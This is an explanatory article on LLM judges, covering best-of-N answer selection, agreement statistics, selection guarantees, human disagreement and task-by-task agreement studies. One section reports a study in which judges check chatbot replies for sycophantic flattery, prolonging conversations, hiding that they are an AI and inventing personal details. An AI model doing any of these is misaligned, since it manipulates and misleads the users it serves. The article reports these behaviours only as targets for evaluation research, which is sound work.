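# Can an LLM judge's agreement with human preferences be guaranteed, and how much agreement does picking the best answer require?

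## LLM judges, human preferences and picking the best of several answers

An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers, or says which of several is better, in place of a person. Developers use LLM judges because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the task of comparing a million pairs of answers, which is more than annotators could reasonably do. Often the judge also selects answers. A system collects several answers to one prompt, the judge rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of answers.

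Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an email to their landlord about broken heating. The model writes four drafts, called candidates. The scores below are invented.

| Draft | Tenant's score (0 to 1) | Judge's score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and firm, names a date for the repair | 0.90 | 7 |
| B: longer and polished, quotes tenancy law | 0.80 | 9 |
| C: polite, asks for nothing definite | 0.50 | 6 |
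| D: angry, gets the address wrong | 0.20 | 2 |

The judge picks B, but the tenant would have sent A. This mistake is plausible, since *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for wordy or fluent text among the known ways in which LLM judges differ from people. Other tenants might rank the drafts differently, but for now one tenant's scores count as the human preference.

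### Three ways of asking the judge

A pointwise judge scores one draft at a time, so four drafts take four calls to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning before the number. The weakness of this method is that drafts can tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, and 17% of the pairs tied. With a 99-point scale, 20% tied. The model computes a probability for every possible score before it prints one, and these probabilities retain some of the information lost in the printed score. Using the probability-weighted average instead of the likeliest score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 88% on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs with a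 known better answer.

A pairwise judge names the better of two answers, which sharply reduces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gave the same GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats. It tied on 59.8% of them when it scored the answers separately and on 3.9% when it compared them. Comparing takes more calls, since four answers make six pairs and ten make 45. Judges also tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues ask about every pair twice, once in each order. To combine the verdicts into a single pick, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, run a round robin in which the winner of each pair earns a point and the highest total wins. This can still end in a draw, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, an inconsistency that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024)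 describes. Comparing also seems to need a stronger model. GPT-4o did better on RewardBench when it compared answers than when it scored them one by one, while the smaller models in the same experiments often did better with separate scores.

A listwise judge sees all the candidates together. *ReGE* (2026), a method for building stronger agents from earlier attempts at a task, uses a simple version in which the judge receives several attempts and must return the label of the one most likely to be fully correct. If the judge produces no readable label in eight tries, the program takes the first attempt on the list. One successful call is enough however many candidates there are, but the judge has to process them all at once.

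### LLM judges and reward models

A reward model reaches a score by another route. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe. People, or automatic checks, mark one of two answers as the better, and developers train a network to output a number r for each answer so that the numbers predict those choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

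P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 3 and 2 give a 73% probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. Only the difference between two rewards has meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses, so a reward of 3 on its own does not show whether an answer is good.

An LLM judge works from written instructions. It can give reasons, and anyone can change its criteria by editing the prompt. The line between LLM judges and reward models is blurry, though. Developers also fine-tune language models specifically for judging, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies LLM judges as "generative" reward models. The theorems about selection require a score for each candidate and some bound on how far the scores stray from the human scores, so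 results proved for reward models also apply to any LLM judge that produces scores and meets the same bound.

### Where best-of-N selection is used

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe the best-of-N algorithm: draw N answers independently from the same model, score each one, and return the answer with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is returned, so doubling every score would not change the result.

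The most direct use is reranking answers before a user sees them. Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges on sets of ten answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The best judge closed about 18% of the gap between the model's default answer and the best of the ten, compared with 11% for the best reward model. Four of the ten judges did worse than simply returning the default answer.

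Developers also select training data this way. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have several models answer each question, score the answers against weighted criteria, and keep the top answer for fine-tuning if it clears a threshold. Otherwise, they discard the question. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 such examples raised the base model Qwen3-14B's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 22.8 to 44.4.

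With agents, the candidates are whole attempts at a task. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had an agent try each of 361 computer tasks ten times and condensed each attempt into a short summary of what changed on the screen. A judge then chose among the summaries in one multiple-choice question. Success with GPT-5 rose from 62.6% for a single attempt to 69.9%. In *FunDM* (2026), a judge chose among about eight recorded runs of a coding agent for each of 100 tasks, and the chosen run passed the hidden tests on 74 tasks.

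A script can check whether a coding run was right, but not whether the tenant's email is good, because the only standard for the email is what a person prefers. The judge's usefulness for the email therefore depends on how closely its choices match people's.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the human's. The four drafts make six pairs, and the judge and the tenant agree on the order of five of them, or 83%. They disagree on A and B, the pair that determines which draft is picked.

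Theorists tend to use the complement of agreement, pairwise error, which is the probability that the judge and the human order two typical answers to the same prompt differently. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define it for two answers drawn independently from the model that generates them, and count half an error when only one of the two, judge or human, rates the answers as tied.

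An agreement rate can be high for a dull reason. Suppose the judge and a person each mark 100 drafts as fit or unfit to send:

| | Person: fit | Person: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fit | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: unfit | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 drafts. But a judge that read nothing and called 90% of drafts fit at random would agree with this person 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out this chance agreement. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

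κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When pairs are shown in random order with no ties, the person prefers the first answer half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 whatever the judge does. Kappa is then 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement rate, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The same agreement rate can reflect different amounts of skill on other tasks, because chance agreement depends on what the judge has to decide.

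The usual measure of agreement between scores is correlation, which is 1 when one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The judge's and the tenant's scores for the four drafts correlate at 0.90, but the tenant still gets the second-best email. Most published correlations pool candidates from many prompts, which makes them even harder to interpret. Landesberg separates out the within-prompt correlation, which is the part relevant to picking the best answer.

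### Three things a guarantee can promise

A selection guarantee is a proved statement about the picked answer. The literature has three main versions, and they are not interchangeable.

- **Favourite guarantee.** The picked answer is the human favourite among the candidates with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a tolerance fixed in advance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, prove a statement of this form for the cases in which the judge is confident enough to answer; in the rest it abstains.
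- **Regret guarantee.** The expected human score of a stated comparison, minus that of the picked answer, is at most ε. The comparison may be the best candidate available. For Huang and colleagues it is another, better model answering the same prompt.
- **Win-rate guarantee.** The probability that people prefer the picked answer to a comparison answer, plus half the probability of a tie, is at least some level w. Sriraman and Block mostly take the comparison to be a fresh answer from the model that wrote the candidates.

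If ε = 0.15, w = 0.6 and the judge picks B, the first promise fails because B is not the favourite. The regret against the best draft is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which is within the limit of 0.15. Against a draft chosen at random from the four, B wins against C and D, loses to A and ties with itself, so its win rate is (2 + ½)/4 = 0.625, which is above the required 0.6.

If the tenant dislikes legal quotations and scores B at 0.52, the order of the drafts is the same, so the win rate is still 0.625. But the regret rises to 0.38, which exceeds the limit. Comparisons carry no information about the size of a gap, so a small pairwise error cannot by itself ensure a small regret in scores, as Sriraman and Block prove in general.

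Picking the favourite is not always enough either, because all the drafts may be poor. If the model wrote four drafts and the tenant scored the best at 0.40, a perfect judge would pick it, but the regret would still be 0.50 compared with a housing adviser whose emails the tenant scores at 0.90.

Whether to guarantee expected score or win rate depends on what the human standard consists of. Sriraman and Block argue for win rates because people mostly supply comparisons, which makes a numerical "true" score something of a fiction. That seems right for emails and essays. When answers are simply correct or incorrect, the choice doesn't matter, because expected score and win rate are then the same up to a constant factor.

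### The small print

Each guarantee rests on different assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that each prompt has a single human favourite, and that the human-labelled cases used to set up the judge (the calibration set) are exchangeable with future cases, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Huang and colleagues need neither assumption. They assume a bound on the judge's squared error, the average of (judge's score − human score)² over typical answers to the prompt. Their result also depends on generator coverage, which is how likely the model is to write good answers.

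A guarantee also depends on what is treated as random. In the one Jung and colleagues prove for pairs, both the calibration set and the new case are drawn at random. With both tolerances at 10%, at least nine calibration sets in ten lead to a confidence threshold at which people agree with at least 90% of the verdicts the judge gives. A weaker kind of result guarantees 90% agreement only on average over calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set might run a judge at 80% without contradicting the theorem. The best-of-N theorems involve no calibration set. The prompt is fixed, and the N answers the model writes are random.

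High average agreement across prompts doesn't guarantee high agreement on each one. If a judge always agrees with people on the easy 90% of prompts but only half the time on the hard 10%, its average agreement is still 95%. Huang and colleagues' bound holds for each prompt separately, but it depends on the judge's error on that prompt, which nobody has measured for a new prompt.

### How much agreement, and how to certify it

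The mathematical problem is to work out how good the picked answer is guaranteed to be when the judge's error is of a given size, and how that guarantee changes with the number of candidates. A separate, statistical problem is to work out what a few hundred human labels can establish about the judge's agreement with people on cases that no person will review.

Guaranteeing a judge's agreement with human preferences and finding how much agreement is needed to pick the best answer are separate problems. A theorem that requires a pairwise error below 5% does not help a team that cannot show its judge's error is that low, and a certificate of 90% agreement on pairs does not establish how often the judge will pick the favourite from ten answers. The existing results are also hard to combine, because the certificates cover only the cases a judge accepts, whereas the best-of-N theorems count its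 errors on all typical candidates, including the close calls on which a cautious judge would have abstained.

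## What "the human preference" is when people disagree

Suppose 60% of tenants prefer draft A of the heating email to draft B, and the judge picks A. The majority agrees, but a randomly chosen tenant has only a 60% chance of agreeing. A panel of housing advisers might all prefer B because it quotes the law. If the judge is supposed to report the distribution of opinion, the correct output is 60% for A and 40% for B, so picking A alone is also wrong.

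Each of the four targets suits a different situation. An assistant that writes emails for one tenant should follow that tenant. A charity that publishes one template for all tenants has more reason to follow the majority, or the advisers if tenants can't tell whether its legal claims are correct. The full distribution suits anyone who has not yet decided how to treat disagreement.

A guarantee of agreement with one target, such as the majority's preference, does not carry over to another, such as a random person's preference. Suppose a judge is guaranteed to agree with the majority 90% of the time, and people split 70/30 on every pair. A randomly drawn person then agrees with the judge 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. Measured agreement also depends on which people are asked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that,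 excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with recruited labelers 85% of the time and with the paper's own authors 92% of the time, though the second figure is based on only 201 votes.

### The agreement ceiling

Take a pair of answers for which a share p of people prefer A. A judge with no information about the particular person picks A with some probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly drawn person is

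qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is linear in q, so it reaches its maximum when the judge either always picks A or always picks B. The highest agreement any judge can reach is therefore max(p, 1 − p), by always picking the majority's choice. Two randomly drawn people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than this maximum.

Suppose people split 95/5 on half the pairs and 60/40 on the other half:

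| Pairs | Ceiling for a judge | Agreement between two random people |
|---|---|---|
| Split 95/5 | 95% | 90.5% |
| Split 60/40 | 60% | 52% |
| All pairs | 77.5% | 71.25% |

A judge can thus beat human–human agreement by 6.25 points just by predicting majorities. It does better because it never sides with the minority, while some people do, and it need not understand anyone better than another person would. If a share m of people hold the majority view, the judge's advantage is (2m − 1)(1 − m), which is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split and largest, at 12.5 points, when they split 75/25.

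Because of this ceiling, no judge's pairwise error against a random person can be below 22.5% on these pairs. A theorem that requires an error below 5% could therefore never apply if "the human" is a random person, but it could if "the human" is the majority. The ceiling does not apply to a judge that has information about the user, such as which emails this tenant has sent before.

A judge can also agree often with individuals but poorly with the majority. Suppose people split 95/5 on half the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, and a judge follows the majority on the first half and the minority on the second. It matches a random person 67.5% of the time, ten points below the ceiling of 77.5%, but it matches the majority on only half the pairs.

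### GPT-4 and the graduate students

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. For the first part of each question, the agreement rates were:

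| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeler | 85% | 66% |
| Two labelers | 81% | 63% |
| A labeler and the labelers' majority | 90% | 81% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that strong LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. Their data support this, at least for GPT-4 and these labelers. GPT-4 did slightly worse on the second part of the questions when ties were counted, matching a labeler's vote 66% of the time, while another labeler matched it 67% of the time.

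Zheng and colleagues explain in their appendix why the comparison did not show that GPT-4 had reached the upper limit of agreement. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. The paper therefore uses the last row of the table as the upper limit for GPT-4, which fell five points short of it without ties and fifteen points short with them.

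Even those limits are probably too high, because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority. If three people vote on a pair that splits the wider population 60/40, on average 76% of them side with the majority of the three, but the highest possible accuracy in predicting a new person's vote is 60%.

The ceiling can also be estimated from how often people agree with each other. If two random people agree on a share h of two-way choices, the ceiling is at least h and at most (1 + √(2h − 1))/2. The lower end applies when people are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and the upper end when every pair has the same split. For h = 81%, the range is 81% to 89%. GPT-4's 85% is in the middle, so it may have been at the ceiling or up to about four points below it. This estimate is rough because the 81% and 85% come from different numbers of votes.

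Leaving out ties also made the task easier. It cut the GPT-4–labeler comparisons from 1,343 to 859, and many of the dropped comparisons were presumably close calls. Among the remaining votes, agreement ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better.

When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. It isn't obvious whether a judge should match the first vote or the revised one.

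### When one person could give either answer

A person who votes for A may think B just as good. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases in which more than one rating is reasonable. Even a single rater asked to mark toxic comments may find a comment toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another.

Most studies of LLM judges use forced choice, in which the rater must give one rating. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply. An invented example shows what forced choice conceals. Two groups of people rate the same draft as fit or unfit to send:

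| | Only "fit" is reasonable | Only "unfit" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced-choice result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% fit |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% fit |

In Group 2, the people who find either rating reasonable choose at random, so half of them answer "unfit" and the two groups' forced-choice results are identical. But a judge that rates the draft "fit" contradicts 30% of Group 1 and nobody in Group 2.

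More forced-choice votes would not determine the response sets. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, such votes do so only if the instructions tell raters what to choose in every case of doubt. Adding a "maybe" option, for use whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, would meet this condition. MT-Bench had a tie button, but its instructions asked labelers to use it sparingly, so some votes for one answer may have come from labelers who considered the two answers tied.

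Forced choice can also make the wrong judge look best, because LLMs and people choose differently when unsure. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small agreed best with people's response sets, but forced-choice validation ranked it second from last and put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first. Across 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their own method selected.

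They want whoever uses the judge to decide how to resolve doubtful cases. A moderator might remove every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic, while a researcher might count only the clearly toxic ones. For best-of-N selection, the same idea suggests a weaker guarantee that may be easier to meet, namely that the person could reasonably have chosen the picked answer as best.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace an annotator

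An agreement rate does not show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of this. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items.

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well the LLM agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the omitted annotator agrees with them.
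2. Compute the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the omitted annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test statistically whether the LLM's share exceeds the annotator's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
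4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three annotators vote A, A and B, and the LLM picks A. When the test omits the person who voted B, the LLM matches both remaining annotators and the omitted person matches neither. When it omits someone who voted A, the LLM and that person each match one of the remaining two. In every case, the LLM does at least as well as the omitted person. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. For numerical ratings, the ideal judge predicts the average.

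The test therefore rewards a judge for representing the group but not for serving the minority. Calderon and colleagues recognise this and suggest a modified version for subjective tasks. The test also lets an LLM pass when it does somewhat worse than an expert. With an allowance of ε = 0.2 and enough items, an LLM that does at least as well as the expert on 75% of items can pass even if the expert does at least as well as the LLM on 85%.

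They tried six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but, with a plain prompt, did not win against any of the three experts. This result is compatible with the 2023 one, despite the apparent tension, because the earlier comparison measured whether average agreement was similar, while this test checks whether the data establish that the LLM is an adequate substitute for particular people. The MT-Bench sample was also small, with 120 items and about two annotators on each.

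An LLM can pass the test even when its agreement with the annotators is low. In WAX, a dataset about the relationship between two associated words, annotators choose from 16 categories, and two of them agree only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed on this dataset while matching the majority on 38% of items. Strong disagreement among annotators usually makes the test harder to pass because it adds noise, but weak annotators are also easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement among the annotators alongside the result.

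*AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version, doesn't require the same annotators to label every item. It repeatedly samples items, draws several human labels for each one and replaces one of those labels with the LLM's. An LLM passes if the mixed panels agree among themselves about as well as the all-human panels. LLMs passed in about half the real-data setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough. A judge that predicts the majority label has an advantage here too, because its label tends to raise a panel's agreement.

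Passing either test can justify using an LLM instead of another annotator. But the best-of-N theorems need a limit on the judge's error when it chooses among several answers, and neither test provides one.

### Matching the whole distribution

Developers can also train a judge to reproduce the disagreement. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the target for each item is the share pᵢ of annotators who gave each label i. Training brings the model's own label probabilities qᵢ closer to these shares by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

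D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If people split 60/40 between two answers, a judge that gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0. A judge that gives 95% and 5% has a divergence of 0.56, using natural logarithms, even though both judges favour the majority's choice. The usual training method uses only the most common label, so it pushes the judge towards certainty on this pair.

A few annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would choose each option. Some MT-Bench pairs may have a single vote, which makes the observed distribution 100% for one option. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model on the distribution that gives the highest loss within a small distance of the observed one. To keep training stable, they also train partly on the most common label. On four datasets, including MT-Bench, their method matched human distributions better than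 training on the most common label alone.

A judge whose probabilities exactly match how people split does not necessarily agree with them more often. In the example with 95/5 and 60/40 splits, a judge that draws each verdict at random from those probabilities behaves like one more person and agrees 71.25% of the time. Always choosing the likelier verdict raises agreement to the ceiling of 77.5%. The probabilities are still useful for a win-rate guarantee because, unlike a verdict alone, they show how large a majority is.

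### When there is no best answer

If a tenant likes drafts A and B equally and prefers both to the rest, a judge can't pick a single favourite, but choosing either draft involves no regret. A guarantee can therefore promise one of the top answers, though Li and colleagues' proof assumes a single favourite.

Majorities create a harder problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal groups of tenants rank three drafts:

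| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of tenants prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each tenant's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so a judge could agree with the majority on every pair and still have no best draft to pick. In a round robin, each draft gets one point, and two thirds of tenants prefer a particular other draft to whichever one wins the tie-break. Each draft has a win rate of exactly 50% against a draft chosen at random from the three, so no judge can do better than choosing at random.

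Average scores avoid cycles, because numbers can always be ranked, possibly with ties. A regret guarantee therefore still makes sense here, but only if one tenant's 0.8 means the same as another's, which votes on pairs can't establish.

It is unclear how often majorities form cycles over real chatbot answers. The nearest evidence, on inconsistency more broadly, comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which evaluators compared six answers to each question, seeing every pair in both orders. On complex tasks, human verdicts on 33% of pairs were inconsistent between the two orders. On average, about 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to fit any ranking, even one with ties. Much of this inconsistency could come from the order of presentation, so these figures don't show how often majorities form cycles.

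Even without a cycle, people can disagree about what "the favourite" means. Suppose 40% of tenants rank the drafts A, B, C, another 35% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25% rank them B, C, A. Draft A has the most first choices, but the other 60% of tenants prefer both B and C to A. Draft B has the fewest first choices, but a majority prefers it to each of the others. Choosing A gives a judge the best chance of picking a random tenant's favourite, though that chance is only 40%, while choosing B gives it the highest win rate.

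## How closely LLM judges agree with people, task by task

How well LLM judges agree with people depends on the model, the kind of text and the quality being rated. Bavaresco and colleagues (2024) found wide variation across all three in JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets of human judgements about language, so they recommended checking a judge against human ratings for each new use. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) summarises those results and then tests 54 judges on one narrow task.

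JudgeBench, another 2024 benchmark with almost the same name, tests whether judges pick the correct answer rather than whether they agree with people. It consists of difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one objectively right answer in each pair. Many strong judges of the time did only slightly better than chance.

### Checking answers against a reference

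Han and colleagues gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a language model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer matched the reference fully, partly or not at all. Three annotators rated the same 1,994 answers as 1, 0.5 or 0. This is close to the easiest job a judge can have, because the judge is given the right answer and only has to recognise it. People also find the task fairly clear, with an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of annotators.

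A judge has to pass two steps:

1. Its scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human scores. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed.
2. Its average kappa with the individual annotators must not fall more than one standard deviation below the usual kappa between two annotators. Of the 36, 27 passed.

The second step uses a z-score,

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, which describes 23 of the 27. The other four have a z above 1, meaning that they agree with people more than people agree with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these four are more reliable than a person or just less sensitive to nuance. Predicting the majority's rating would produce the same pattern.

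The second step is there because correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently harsher than people. In an example from the paper, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. In the actual results, though, a higher correlation cutoff in the first step would have selected the same judges. The 27 judges that passed both steps had the 27 highest correlations, all at 0.826 or above. The nine that failed the second step had correlations between 0.800 and 0.823.

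Judges with a kappa as low as 0.753 passed, and only five of the 54 matched the human figure of 0.801. Han and colleagues recalculate the human average for each judge, and their published z-scores cross zero at a kappa of about 0.78. The standard deviation used in those scores is also unreliable, because three annotators make only three pairs.

### Five tasks with harder criteria

Most judging tasks have no reference answer or need more than a comparison with one. In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), judges decided whether chatbot replies broke rules against behaviour such as flattering the user or claiming to have a body. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge checked formulas that models had proposed as scientific laws. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from BenGER, a benchmark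 of German law exam cases.

Two studies compared LLM judges with working specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and LLMs to compare answers to questions that doctors had asked an AI tool. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tested judges on the output of ChatInvent, an assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca.

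| Study | Task | Judge | People and sample | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Matching a reference answer | Mixtral 8x22B, the best of 54 | 3 annotators, 1,994 answers | κ 0.813 | κ 0.801 |
| Huang, Zhu and colleagues | Spotting broken rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 annotators, 180 replies | κ 0.65 | κ 0.73 |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues | Validity of formulas | GPT-5.4 mini | 5 experts, 135 items | κ 0.82 with the majority | A range that includes 0.82 |
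| Zubaer and colleagues, on BenGER | Law exams | BenGER's judge | 3 blind gradings per answer in a subset | κ 0.60, correlation 0.76 | See the discussion of law marks below |
| Feng, Patel and colleagues | Clinical answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 3 | 149 physicians, 1,156 comparisons | Rank correlation 0.467 | 74% to 77% agreement |
| Granqvist and colleagues | Drug-discovery assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 4 | 5 experts, 30 answers on 4 criteria | 87% match with the majority | Weighted κ 0.59 |

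The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. A majority is easier to match than a single person, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The medical figure compares rankings of four AI systems rather than verdicts on single answers. Only the last two columns within a row can be compared, and only when both use the same measure.

### Precise criteria matter more than easy subjects

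The judges did much better at assessing proposed laws of physics than at spotting flattery. In the study by Huang, Liu and colleagues, the judge checks each proposed formula against a fixed list of requirements for the problem and can run code to test it. Each problem also has a second version, in which the model must find a hidden formula and the judge, which is given that formula, rates how much of its structure the model recovered. On this second version, the judge's weighted kappa with the experts' majority was 0.84. A different judge, GPT-4.1, reached 0.77 when deciding whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. These figures all fall within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

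*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) shows the same contrast within one study, which tested AI agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Judges and people agreed well on the agents' final output, with kappas of 0.75 for the description and 0.86 for task accuracy. They agreed less on whether the agent had a sound plan for checking its explanation (kappa 0.48), and the human annotators also agreed less with each other on that point.

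Flattery has no such checklist. Huang, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 replies for each of nine rules and had two people label every reply:

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Failing to disclose being an AI | 80% | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
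| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |

A judge can spot a claim to have grown up in Ohio from the text alone, but to recognise flattery it has to decide how much praise the user deserved. People seem to share a sense of this that the judges lack. The samples are small, so gaps of five or ten points could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4's gap of 37.5 points on prolonging the conversation is too large to be chance.

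Claude probably agreed with people more than the other two judges did partly because of the method. The researchers revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, but didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Using the same written rule on the same replies, GPT-5.4 labeled 79% as attempts to prolong the conversation, while Claude labeled 49% that way. Different wording might have brought GPT-5.4 closer to people, so its low agreement figures apply to the model with this particular prompt.

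Criteria can also be extracted from a reference answer to the same question. Zubaer and colleagues do this for legal questions with a method called DeCE, which scores each new answer on the extracted criteria. Its scores correlated with expert judgement at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that scored each answer directly. Feng, Patel and colleagues are more sceptical of rubrics in medicine, arguing that a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good. They cite work in which head-to-head comparison was substantially more accurate, particularly in fields that require expertise. The two positions are compatible if the problem is with generic rubrics, since DeCE's criteria are specific to each question.

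### When the experts disagree with each other

The kappa of 0.60 on law exams is lower than the 0.82 on scientific formulas, but law markers also disagree widely with each other. Zubaer and colleagues cite work in which many markers regraded the same exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. On average, the harshest and most generous marks for one answer differed by 6.47 points. No judge could agree closely with all of these markers, although two chosen at random would usually differ by less, because 6.47 is the average gap between the extremes of a large group.

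Agreement also varies within law. In a comparison of 27 models' marks with those of German examiners, agreement was far higher on public-law scripts than on criminal-law ones. A team that validated its judge only on public law would have overestimated its agreement with examiners on criminal law, even with the same country, exam format and marking scale. Pooling several models' marks raised weighted kappa by as much as 0.15 over a single model.

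Physicians also disagree a good deal. When two of them compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness and quality of sources, but only 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer. Feng, Patel and colleagues matched graders to questions by speciality, so a lack of relevant training is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

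The LLM judges saw the same pairs, and they generally agreed with the physicians about which of the four AI systems was best. It was OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. They did worse on the order of the other three. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so the averages over the five criteria translate as follows:

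| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| Panel of LLMs | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

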